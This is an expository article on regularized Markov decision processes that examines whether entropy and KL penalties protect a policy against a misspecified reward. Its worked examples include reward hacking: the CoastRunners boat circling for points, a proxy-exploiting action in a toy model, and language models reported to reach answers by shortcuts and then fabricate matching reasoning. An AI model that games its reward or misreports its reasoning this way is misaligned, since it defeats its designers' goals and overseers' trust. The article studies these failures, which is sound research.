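# Regularized Markov decision processes and robustness to a misspecified reward

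## Decision problems, misspecified rewards and the penalty term

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of choices in which each choice brings a reward and affects what can happen next. It is the standard model behind reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns behaviour from rewards rather than worked examples. A regularized MDP subtracts from the objective a penalty that depends on the policy, the rule for choosing actions. The penalty usually measures how predictable the policy is, or how much it differs from another policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a language model on a reward learned from human judgements, optimizes an objective of this kind.

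People who use the penalty often defend it as a safeguard against a misspecified reward. The reward a designer writes down, or a model learns from human ratings, rarely matches what the designer wants, and a policy that stays random or near a trusted starting point seems to have less room to exploit the mismatch. How far that defence holds is largely a mathematical question, and stating it precisely requires a few definitions.

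### The parts of a decision problem

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose state is a single camera image. The robot can be moving at different speeds when it captures two identical images, and its future depends on its speed, so the state has to include speed as well.

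Most of what follows uses a toy problem with one real decision. A boat is on a race course. It can *circle*, which earns 1 point and leaves it on the course, or *finish*, which earns 8 points and ends the race, after which it earns no more points. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy π gives each action a probability in each state, written π(a|s). Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, lists two purposes for the discount factor. It keeps the sum finite when the process never ends, and it gives earlier rewards more weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The discount factor can also be read as the chance that the process continues for one more step, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to a horizon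 of about ten steps.

Two functions record how good things are under a policy. The state value v(s) is the expected return from state s. The action value q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) q(s, a), where q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected v of the next state).

Suppose the boat tosses a fair coin at each step. Then v = ½(1 + 0.9v) + ½ × 8, which gives v ≈ 8.18 on the course. Circling once and then returning to the coin has an action value of 1 + 0.9 × 8.18 ≈ 8.36, against 8 for finishing, so the coin is not the best policy. To find the best one, replace the average over actions with a maximum:

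v*(s) = maxₐ q*(s, a).

Repeated substitution solves this equation. If the first guess for the value of being on the course is 0, the first round gives the larger of 1 and 8, which is 8. The next gives the larger of 1 + 0.9 × 8 and 8, which is 8.2. Later rounds give 8.38, 8.54 and so on up to 10, the value of circling forever, with each round multiplying the remaining error by 0.9. Before adding any penalty, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) recall in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that the method works in general, because one round of the Bellman equation multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ, so there is exactly one solution.

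### Why the best policy is deterministic, and why it jumps

The optimal boat never mixes its two actions, for a reason that applies to MDPs more generally. In any state, the expected action value under a policy is a weighted average of the q values. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so putting all the probability on one of the best actions loses nothing. The value of a policy that does this in every state satisfies the same equation as v*, and since that equation has only one solution, the policy attains v*. The general theorem, which Bista credits to Puterman's 1994 textbook, is that under standard assumptions a discounted MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step.

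The drawback is that a small change in the reward can completely change the optimal policy. If circling still earns 1 point and the prize for finishing is 9.99 points, the optimal policy circles forever. If the prize is 10.01, it finishes at once. The optimal value rises only from 10 to 10.01, but the probability of circling drops from 1 to 0.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves for MDPs in general that optimal values are stable under small changes in reward, but optimal policies need not be. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal action value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), because the changes can at worst add up over the discounted future. To show that policies can be unstable, the proof starts with a state in which several actions tie for best. Raising the q value of one of them by ε and solving the Bellman equation for the reward gives a new reward that differs from the old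 one by at most (1 + γ)ε. Under the new reward, that action is the only optimal one in that state, however small ε is. A policy that randomizes evenly among the best actions is also unstable, because with m tied actions an arbitrarily small change in reward can move a share (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is at least half.

A small change in the reward changes the best action only near a tie. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives an example in which the reward is c times the position x. The best action is right when c is positive and left when c is negative, so a small change in c matters only near zero. Xu argues that exact ties are common in language models, where many different chains of reasoning lead to the same correct answer and earn the same reward.

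A jump at a tie also loses almost no value under the reward that produced the tie, since the two actions are worth the same. The loss becomes large when a different reward matters instead.

### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward expresses what the designer wants. The proxy reward is the imperfect one that the algorithm optimizes. Their difference is the reward error:

Δ(s, a) = proxy reward − true reward,

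which is positive where the proxy overrates an action.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, December 2016) describes a classic case in which the training algorithm worked but the reward was misspecified. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20 percent higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) later classed the points as a shaping reward, which is given for intermediate steps to make the real goal easier to learn, but which in this case changed the optimal policy.

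The same failure occurs in the toy boat example if its points are the proxy reward and the true reward is 8 for finishing and 0 for circling, so that Δ is 0 for finishing and 1 for circling. Finishing at once has a return of 8 under both rewards, while circling forever has a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 0. Choosing circling over finishing therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, which is called reward hacking or overoptimization. The error is only one point per step, but it recurs at every step of circling and adds 10 to the return.

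To keep account of where a policy collects its errors, one needs the occupancy measure μ(s, a), the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, scale it by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1. For the boat that circles for ever, all the weight lies on circling. For the boat that finishes at once, 0.1 lies on finishing and 0.9 on the time after the race. The return is then the average reward under μ, divided by 1 − γ: 0.1 × 8 / 0.1 = 8 for the second boat, as before. Because this is linear in the reward, the error in the return follows directly:

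proxy return − true return = Σ μ(s, a) Δ(s, a) / (1 − γ).

A reward error affects a policy's return only through the states and actions the policy visits. An error that is the same everywhere is harmless because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Optimizing the proxy is risky because it moves the occupancy measure μ towards states and actions where the proxy reward is high, including those where it is too high.

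Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each but rewards it only for the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only choose which rooms to clean. Once all randomized policies are allowed, however, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. This again follows from linearity, because two non-constant linear functions that rank policies differently disagree along some direction, and randomized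 policies leave room to move in that direction.

Almost any imperfect proxy can be hacked in principle, and proxies are usually imperfect. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a designer would have to weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and many other factors, many of them hard to measure. In RLHF the reward is learned from data, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) attributes its errors to insufficient data and to the biases of the people who supply it. Rewards that a program can check automatically are imperfect too. Xu reviews reports of language models that were rewarded only for correct final answers, reached those answers by shortcuts and then made up reasoning to match. It remains unclear how far optimization will push a policy to exploit such flaws, and whether a penalty can limit this.

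### Entropy and KL divergence

The two common penalties come from information theory. The entropy of a policy in a state measures its randomness and equals −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), with natural logarithms throughout. For a boat that circles with probability 0.9 and finishes with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.325. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability gives entropy log 2 ≈ 0.693, the maximum for two actions, and a deterministic policy has entropy 0.

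The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the policy with a reference policy π0:

KL(π‖π0) = Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ).

The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference agree and positive otherwise. The same boat's policy has a divergence of 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.368 from a fair coin, and 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9) ≈ 1.758 from a reference that finishes nine times in ten. If the reference gives an action zero probability, any policy that uses that action has infinite divergence.

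The divergence from a uniform reference is always the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, here 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Rewarding entropy and penalizing KL divergence from the uniform policy therefore differ by a constant and lead to the same optimal policy, as long as every state offers the same number of actions. A KL penalty is more general because the reference can be any policy. *Matryoshka Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) adopts it for this reason.

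### The penalized objective

A regularized MDP asks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − τ Ω(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that π produces, and π(·|s) is the list of its action probabilities in state s. The regularizer Ω is a convex function of those probabilities: negative entropy for an entropy bonus, KL(π‖π0) for a KL penalty. The penalty weight τ, also known as the temperature, sets its strength, and τ = 0 gives back the ordinary MDP. The reward r is whichever reward the algorithm optimizes, which in practice means the proxy. RLHF papers mostly write β for τ, as does Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, who notes that a uniform reference yields maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, while RLHF takes the pretrained model as its reference.

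The penalty accrues at every step, like the reward. The boat that circles with probability 0.9 has an ordinary value of 1.7/0.19 ≈ 8.95. With τ = 1 and a fair coin as reference, it incurs a penalty of 0.368 each time it chooses on the course, so its penalized value is (1.7 − 0.368)/0.19 ≈ 7.01. Unlike a reward, Ω depends on the probabilities of all the actions, not just on the action taken. The objective in each state is therefore no longer a plain average of q values, and the argument for a deterministic optimum fails. With entropy or KL, the best policy is a softmax, whose probabilities vary smoothly with q.

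Researchers give several reasons for adding a penalty term. A penalty that keeps the policy random helps exploration, because the policy keeps trying actions it might otherwise drop too early. A KL penalty towards the previous policy keeps each update small, so that estimates made from recently collected data remain reliable. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, such as a pretrained language model, preserves behaviour that already works. A penalty may also make the resulting policy robust to errors in the reward, which Kwa and colleagues call the main purpose of the KL term in RLHF.

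These reasons need separate evidence, since a penalty can improve exploration without protecting against a wrong reward. We focus here on robustness: which reward errors Δ a given Ω and τ protect against, what we give up for that protection, and whether it improves performance under the true reward.

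## How the penalty changes the optimal policy

Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on actions with the highest q value. A penalty makes it spread the probability across actions in proportions that depend on the regularizer. Geist and colleagues derive those proportions for any strongly convex regularizer (one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola), such as negative entropy or the KL divergence. They subtract the penalty in the step that evaluates a policy, then follow the ordinary theory of MDPs.

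### Evaluating a policy with the penalty included

Take any guess v at the values of the states, and compute the action values q from it. For a fixed policy π, one round of the ordinary Bellman equation replaces v(s) with the average of q under π. The regularized evaluation operator also subtracts the penalty:

[T_π v](s) = Σₐ π(a|s) q(s, a) − τ Ω(π(·|s)).

In the earlier example, the boat circles with probability 0.9, the reference is a fair coin, and τ = 1. Each round replaces v with 1.7 + 0.81v − 0.368. Starting from 0, the rounds give 1.33, 2.41, 3.28 and so on, converging to the boat's penalized value of 7.01.

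The convergence proof barely changes. The penalty depends on π but not on v, so it cancels when we subtract the updates of two guesses, and each round still multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. The guesses converge to the ordinary value of π for the reward r − τΩ.

### A smoothed maximum

To find the best policy, maximize this expression over all action distributions p in each state. The result is the convex conjugate of the regularizer, written Ω*:

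max over p of [ Σₐ p(a) q(a) − τ Ω(p) ] = τ Ω*(q/τ).

Geist and colleagues describe the conjugate as a smoothed maximum. For example, with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy over two actions and τ = 1, the conjugate of the action values q₁ and q₂ is log(½e^q₁ + ½e^q₂). For the values 8.1 and 8 this is 8.05, almost exactly their average. For 10 and 8 it is 9.43, and for 100 and 8 it is 99.31, which is the maximum minus log 2. The conjugate is therefore close to the average when the values differ by much less than τ, and close to the maximum minus a constant when they differ by much more.

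The slope of the smoothed maximum gives the best distribution. If q(a) rises by a tiny amount ε, the distribution that was best before keeps its probabilities and its objective value rises by p(a)ε, where p(a) is the probability it gives to action a. Readjusting the distribution adds only a term of order ε², so the derivative of the smoothed maximum with respect to q(a) is p(a). With values 10 and 8, the boat circles with probability 0.881, and raising the first value by 0.1 raises the smoothed maximum by 0.089, which is about 0.881 × 0.1. In symbols, the regularized greedy policy is the gradient ∇Ω*(q/τ).

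An ordinary maximum has a slope of 1 for the best action and 0 for the others, and these slopes switch abruptly at a tie. Strong convexity of the penalty prevents these jumps by limiting the change in the probabilities to a fixed multiple of the change in q.

### Why there is exactly one optimal policy

Putting the smoothed maximum into the Bellman equation gives the regularized optimality operator:

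[T* v](s) = τ Ω*(q(s, ·)/τ).

This operator also brings any two guesses closer together by a factor of γ. To prove this, suppose that guess v₁ gives the higher result at some state, and let π₁ be the greedy policy for v₁. Applying T* to the other guess, v₂, gives at least as much as evaluating π₁ on v₂, because T* takes the best policy. The gap between the two results is therefore no larger than the gap from evaluating π₁ on both guesses, and the evaluation operator brings guesses closer by a factor of γ. Repeated application of T* thus converges to a single value function v*.

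No policy has a penalized value above v* in any state. For any guess and any policy π, T* gives at least as much as T_π. Both operators also preserve order, so a higher guess never leads to a lower result. Applying T* n times therefore gives at least as much as applying T_π n times to the same guess. As n grows, the first result converges to v* and the second to the penalized value of π, so v* is at least as high in every state. The greedy policy for v* attains this bound, because for that policy T_π and T* both return v* when applied to v*.

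Strong convexity also makes the optimal policy unique. If two actions tie for the highest value in an ordinary MDP, every way of dividing the probability between them is optimal. With a strongly convex penalty, only one distribution in each state attains the smoothed maximum. For example, if all actions in a state have the same q value, the only optimal choice under a KL penalty is to follow the reference policy.

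### The policy under a KL penalty

For the KL penalty there is a short derivation that needs no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, uses only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions agree. Define

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp(q(s, a)/τ) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(q(s, a)/τ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives q(s, a) = τ log Z(s) + τ log(π*(a|s)/π0(a|s)). Substituting this into the penalized objective for an arbitrary policy π makes the terms in π0 cancel:

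Σₐ π(a|s) q(s, a) − τ KL(π‖π0) = τ log Z(s) − τ KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is smallest when π = π*. The optimal policy is therefore the reference multiplied by exp(q/τ) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Its value is

v*(s) = τ log Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(q(s, a)/τ).

Statisticians call this operation an exponential tilt of the reference. It changes the odds between two actions by a factor that depends only on the difference in their q values:

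π*(a|s)/π*(b|s) = π0(a|s)/π0(b|s) × exp((q(s, a) − q(s, b))/τ).

Since v* = τ log Z, the optimal policy can also be written as π* = π0 exp((q − v*)/τ). It makes an action more likely than the reference policy does exactly when the action's q value exceeds v*, the penalized value of the state. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) obtain the same form for undiscounted average reward per step in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. Dymetman traces the formula from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics through control theory to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and adds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

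The derivation also shows that, in a single state, a policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly τ KL(π‖π*). *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) extends this to processes with a fixed number of steps, where the shortfall is τ times the expected sum of these divergences over the states that π visits.

### Penalties that lie in the future

The q in the exponent is more than the immediate reward. It includes the value of what follows, and that value already counts later penalties. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, state the optimality equation in terms of q alone. For a KL penalty it reads

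q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[ τ log Σ_b π0(b|s′) exp(q(s′, b)/τ) ],

where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions b available there.

For the boat, with a fair coin as reference and τ = 1, solving this equation gives a value of 8.22 on the course, against 10 without the penalty. Circling has a q value of 8.40 and finishing has 8, so the boat circles with probability 0.60. Tilting the coin by the unpenalized values, 10 and 8, would have given a probability of 0.88. Circling loses value because it brings the boat back to the same choice, where it must either deviate from the coin's probabilities and incur a penalty or follow them and give up reward. Finishing ends the race, so the boat incurs no further penalties.

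More generally, a state has a high penalized value when the reference policy already chooses good actions there. The optimal policy favors actions that lead to such states and avoids states where it would have to depart far from the reference to get a good return.

Future terms can also make the policy worse. Suppose an entropy bonus with τ = 1 replaces the KL penalty. The two are not equivalent here, because there are no actions to choose between after the race ends. Each decision on the course can earn a bonus of up to log 2, while finishing forfeits all later bonuses. The boat circles with probability 0.93. Its true return, which counts only the prize for finishing, is 3.4, compared with 7.0 under the KL penalty.

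Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, examined this effect in soft actor-critic, a widely used entropy-regularized algorithm. They found that the bonus sometimes made the policy too optimistic or too pessimistic, especially in tasks that can end. In their experiments, leaving entropy out of q and applying it only when choosing actions gave comparable or better performance. They recommend either removing the bonus from q or shifting it so that its average is zero. For the boat, leaving the bonus out of q lowers the probability of circling from 0.93 to 0.61.

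A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so the penalties accumulate across tokens. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) computes the optimal q values backwards from the last token, where q equals the reward for the finished answer, and takes a smoothed maximum at each earlier token. Because there is no discounting and no reward before the end, the q value of each token equals the penalized value of the state that follows it. Multiplying the reference probabilities and the factors exp((q − v*)/τ) along the whole answer therefore cancels the intermediate values and leaves the reference probability of the complete answer times exp(reward/τ), up to a constant for each prompt. This means one can treat a whole answer as a single action.

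### A three-action example

The following problem isolates the effect of a wrong reward. It has one state and ends after one action, so q equals the reward. Its three actions can stand for answers from a language model: a *plain* one, a *good* one, and one that *exploits* a flaw in the learned reward.

| | plain | good | exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy π0 | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 2 | 6 |
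| True reward | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Reward error Δ | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The proxy is correct for the two actions that make up 99.9 percent of the reference's behaviour and badly wrong for the third. Tilting the reference by the proxy gives these optimal policies:

| Penalty weight τ | π(plain) | π(good) | π(exploit) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (τ → ∞) | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
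| 4 | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.003 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.518 | 0.010 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.592 | 0.081 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.115 | 0.861 | 5.42 | −3.19 |
| τ → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.00 | −4.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises slightly, peaks just below τ = 2, and then falls sharply. Below about τ = 1.24, the policy earns less true reward than the reference policy, which earns 1.394.

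The exponential in the tilt causes the collapse. The tilt multiplies the odds of good relative to plain by exp(1/τ), and the odds of exploit relative to plain by exp(5/τ). At τ = 2 these factors are 1.6 and 12. Under the reference, plain is 600 times as likely as exploit, so a factor of 12 still leaves exploit rare. At τ = 0.5 the factors are 7.4 and about 22,000, and exploit becomes 37 times as likely as plain.

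The same calculation explains why the true reward improves at first. Each unit of probability moved from plain to good adds 1 to the true reward, while each unit moved to exploit subtracts 5. When τ falls from 4 to 2, the probability of good rises by 0.059 and that of exploit by only 0.006, so the true reward rises. When τ falls from 2 to 1, the increases are 0.074 and 0.071, and the true reward falls because exploit subtracts much more than good adds.

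*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar setting. A language model almost always produces a good output but has a small probability ε of producing a bad one, and the surrogate reward mistakenly ranks the bad outputs higher. The surrogate's average error on samples from the original model is proportional to ε, so it looks accurate. But as the penalty weakens, the optimal policy concentrates on the bad outputs. In the three-action example, the average error under the reference policy is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, and a reviewer who read a thousand sampled answers would expect to see the exploit action once.

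Both calculations give the exact optimum of the penalized objective. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training reaches this optimum, which they describe as a simplification. An actual training run may stop short of it.

### What happens without a reference

An entropy bonus does not use a reference policy. With Shannon entropy, the kind used so far, the solution is the softmax, π(a|s) ∝ exp(q(s, a)/τ), which is the KL solution for a uniform reference. In the three-action example, this removes the 600-to-1 advantage of plain over exploit. At τ = 2, the softmax gives exploit a probability of 0.82, and the true reward is −3.00. A larger bonus helps only a little. At τ = 4, the true reward is −1.80. As τ grows without limit, the policy becomes uniform and the true reward approaches −0.33, which no value of τ exceeds.

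With Shannon entropy as the regularizer, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, however low its q value. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2019) explains why with a general criterion. For regularizers that sum a term f(π(a|s)) over the actions, the criterion is whether the slope of f at zero is finite. For Shannon entropy, f(x) = −x log x, and the slope grows without limit as x approaches zero. Giving an unused action a tiny probability therefore increases the entropy term by more than it reduces the reward. If the slope at zero is finite, an action with a sufficiently low q value gets zero probability once τ is small enough.

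Some Tsallis entropies, a family that includes Shannon entropy, have a finite slope. The usual choice is the penalty Ω(π) = ½(Σₐ π(a|s)² − 1). Completing the square shows that the best distribution is the one closest to q/τ in Euclidean distance. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, call this projection sparsemax. They compute it by subtracting the same threshold from every q/τ and replacing negative results with zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining numbers sum to 1.

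Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, applied sparsemax to MDPs because a softmax policy puts more total probability on poor actions as their number grows. Sparsemax keeps several near-optimal actions and gives the rest zero probability. Their example is an autonomous vehicle with several good routes, which can switch if an accident blocks one. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) also notes that a smaller τ leaves fewer actions in the policy.

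That is useful if the reward is right, but in the three-action example sparsemax drops the wrong actions. At τ = 8 it keeps all three, with probabilities 0.083 for plain, 0.208 for good and 0.708 for exploit. At τ = 5 it keeps only good (0.1) and exploit (0.9), and at τ = 4 and below it keeps only exploit. Li and colleagues warn that a softmax may be unsafe because it keeps terrible actions, but a regularizer can identify a terrible action only by its q value, which here comes from the proxy.

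A KL penalty can also exclude actions, but by a different rule. An action with zero probability under π0 keeps zero probability for every τ, since multiplying zero by exp(q/τ) leaves zero. As *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* notes, weakening the penalty therefore recovers ordinary dynamic programming over only the actions that the reference can take. If the reference in the example were (0.6, 0.4, 0), the true reward would rise steadily towards 2 as τ fell. Good actions can be excluded too, and no proxy reward, however high or accurate, can bring back an action that the reference never takes.

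The result under a KL penalty therefore depends heavily on how the reference treats the overrated action. Keeping τ = 2 and the same proxy, but changing the reference, gives:

| Reference policy (plain, good, exploit) | True reward of the reference | True reward after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| (0.600, 0.400, 0) | 1.40 | 1.52 |
| (0.600, 0.399, 0.001) | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| (0.590, 0.400, 0.010) | 1.35 | 1.04 |
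| Uniform (same as an entropy bonus) | −0.33 | −3.00 |

Raising the reference probability of exploit from 0.1 to 1 percent turns the improvement into a loss. In this example, the protection comes from a reference that almost never takes the overrated action, not from randomness. The softmax at τ = 4 is more random than the policy tilted from the original reference at τ = 2 (entropy 0.94 versus 0.74), but its true reward is lower (−1.80 versus 1.47).

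## Soft and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning within the framework

Soft reinforcement learning is the case in which the regularizer Ω is negative entropy, Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). The smoothed maximum is then

v*(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(q(s, a)/τ),

and the optimal policy is the softmax of q/τ. The word "soft" refers to this stand-in for the maximum. Most of the algorithms are older than the general theory. Their inventors wanted to make control problems easier to solve, to model human behaviour, to learn from noisy samples or to explore more widely, and for some of these purposes the penalty can fade before learning ends. A penalty that fades cannot correct a wrong reward, so it matters which algorithms keep it.

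### Origins in control theory and the study of behaviour

In a linearly solvable MDP, which Todorov introduced in 2006, the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. It incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence between those probabilities and the passive dynamics, which describe how the system moves without control. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that without this KL cost, the controller would send the system to the lowest-cost state with certainty. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) points out that the passive dynamics also give physically impossible moves zero probability, so a controller that gave such a move positive probability would incur an infinite cost.

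Let c(s) be the cost of being in state s and p(s′|s) the passive dynamics. With τ = 1, the lowest achievable total cost v satisfies

v(s) = c(s) − log Σ p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)).

Substituting z = exp(−v), known as the desirability, gives

z(s) = exp(−c(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′).

This equation is linear in z, so linear algebra can solve it. *Goal Kernel Planning* (2020) writes it as an eigenvector problem. The optimal transition probabilities are the passive ones multiplied by z(s′) and rescaled to sum to one, which is the same exponential tilt as before.

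Suppose the boat drifts, staying on the course or leaving it with equal probability, and each step on the course costs 1. Without control, its average total cost is 2. With z = 1 once the boat has left the course, the equation is z = e⁻¹(½z + ½), so z = 0.225 and the lowest total cost is 1.49. The controller raises the probability of leaving from 0.5 to 0.82. The method requires an undiscounted problem, because discounting would replace z(s′) with a power of it and make the equation nonlinear.

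Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005) deals with controlling continuous motion under random noise. According to the history in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), Kappen showed that a certain class of these problems can be solved with path integrals, a technique from quantum mechanics that sums over possible paths. The cost of control in these problems is quadratic. If the noise is normally distributed with variance σ², shifting its mean by u gives a KL divergence of u²/(2σ²), so a quadratic cost inversely proportional to the noise variance is a KL penalty with the uncontrolled motion as its reference. Theodorou and Todorov connected path integral control and KL control in 2012. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) notes that the KL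 problem becomes a maximum-entropy problem when the passive dynamics are uniform.

Brian Ziebart also derived the soft Bellman equation, but through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that explains observed behaviour. His 2010 thesis is titled *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. A deterministic policy is a poor model of people because it gives zero probability to their mistakes. Ziebart instead chose the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the observed behaviour on average. Causal entropy measures the randomness of each action given only what has happened so far.

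Entropy makes the optimal policy unique for a given reward, but many rewards share the same optimal policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rewards compatible with a policy differ by f(s) − γE[f(s′)], where f can be any function of the state. In the boat example, if f is 5 on the course and 0 after the race, circling earns 1.5 instead of 1 and finishing earns 13 instead of 8, yet the optimal policy stays the same for every τ. A reward error Δ of this form is harmless even without a penalty, because it shifts the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount.

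### G-learning and noisy estimates

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for unknown environments, estimates q from samples and updates each estimate using the maximum estimated value over the next actions. This maximum tends to pick the action whose value is most overestimated because of noise. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. Their algorithm, G-learning, replaces the maximum with the smoothed maximum for a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. Each update moves the estimate of q(s, a) towards a one-sample version of the KL optimality equation from the previous section.

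For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and the estimate of each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, the larger estimate averages 0.5. Q-learning would pass this error on to earlier states. With a uniform reference, the smoothed maximum reduces this error to 0.22 at τ = 1 and 0.06 at τ = 4.

With a fixed τ, G-learning converges to the penalized optimum. Fox and colleagues instead write the penalty weight as 1/β and increase β in proportion to the number of updates, so the algorithm gradually turns into Q-learning. They do this because the estimates are at first too noisy to justify a deterministic policy but become accurate enough as learning proceeds.

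This schedule suits sampling noise, which shrinks as data accumulate. More data do not correct a misspecified reward, because they only make the estimate of the proxy more accurate. If τ falls to zero in the three-action example, the policy ends up choosing exploit, which has a true reward of −4, even if the algorithm has removed the noise.

### Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, brought the soft Bellman equation to neural networks and continuous actions. Their algorithm, soft Q-learning, trains a network to predict the target

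q̂ = r + γτ log Σ_b exp(q(s′, b)/τ).

The term after γ is the smoothed maximum, so the target is a one-sample estimate of what the regularized optimality operator T* computes. For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral, and the algorithm estimates it from sampled actions. A second network learns to draw actions from the softmax. The aim was a policy that captures many good ways of doing a task, because such a policy helps exploration and gives later training a better starting point.

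Soft actor-critic splits the computation in two. An actor network represents the policy, and a critic network estimates q for that policy. As Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, derive it, the critic's target is

q̂ = r + γE[q(s′, b) − τ log π(b|s′)], with b drawn from π.

The expectation is the penalized value of the next state under the current policy, so this step applies the evaluation operator T_π. The actor then moves towards the policy that minimizes

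KL(π(·|s) ‖ exp(q(s, ·)/τ)/Z(s)).

By the KL identity in the previous section, this is the same as maximizing expected q plus the entropy bonus. The actor's step therefore approximates the greedy policy ∇Ω*(q/τ).

Suppose the boat's current estimates are 10 for circling and 8 for finishing, with τ = 1. For circling, soft Q-learning uses the target 1 + 0.9 log(e¹⁰ + e⁸) = 10.11. If soft actor-critic's current policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, its target is 1 + 0.9 × (9 + 0.693) = 9.72. Once the actor has moved to the softmax policy, which circles with probability 0.881, soft actor-critic's target is also 10.11.

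Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions, alternating full evaluation with this policy update converges to the best policy the actor can represent. The actor is often restricted to Gaussian policies, which have one peak, so it may be unable to match a softmax with several peaks. In practice the algorithm takes only a small step on each network before switching to the other. Geist and colleagues therefore consider it closer to value iteration, the repeated application of T*, than to policy iteration, from which its inventors derived it.

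A later version, presented in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), adjusts τ to meet a set minimum average entropy, so the user does not have to choose τ. In the three-action example, a minimum of 0.94 would lead to τ = 4. Doubling every proxy reward would raise τ to 8 and leave the policy unchanged. This removes the dependence on the scale of the reward but does not correct errors in the ranking of actions.

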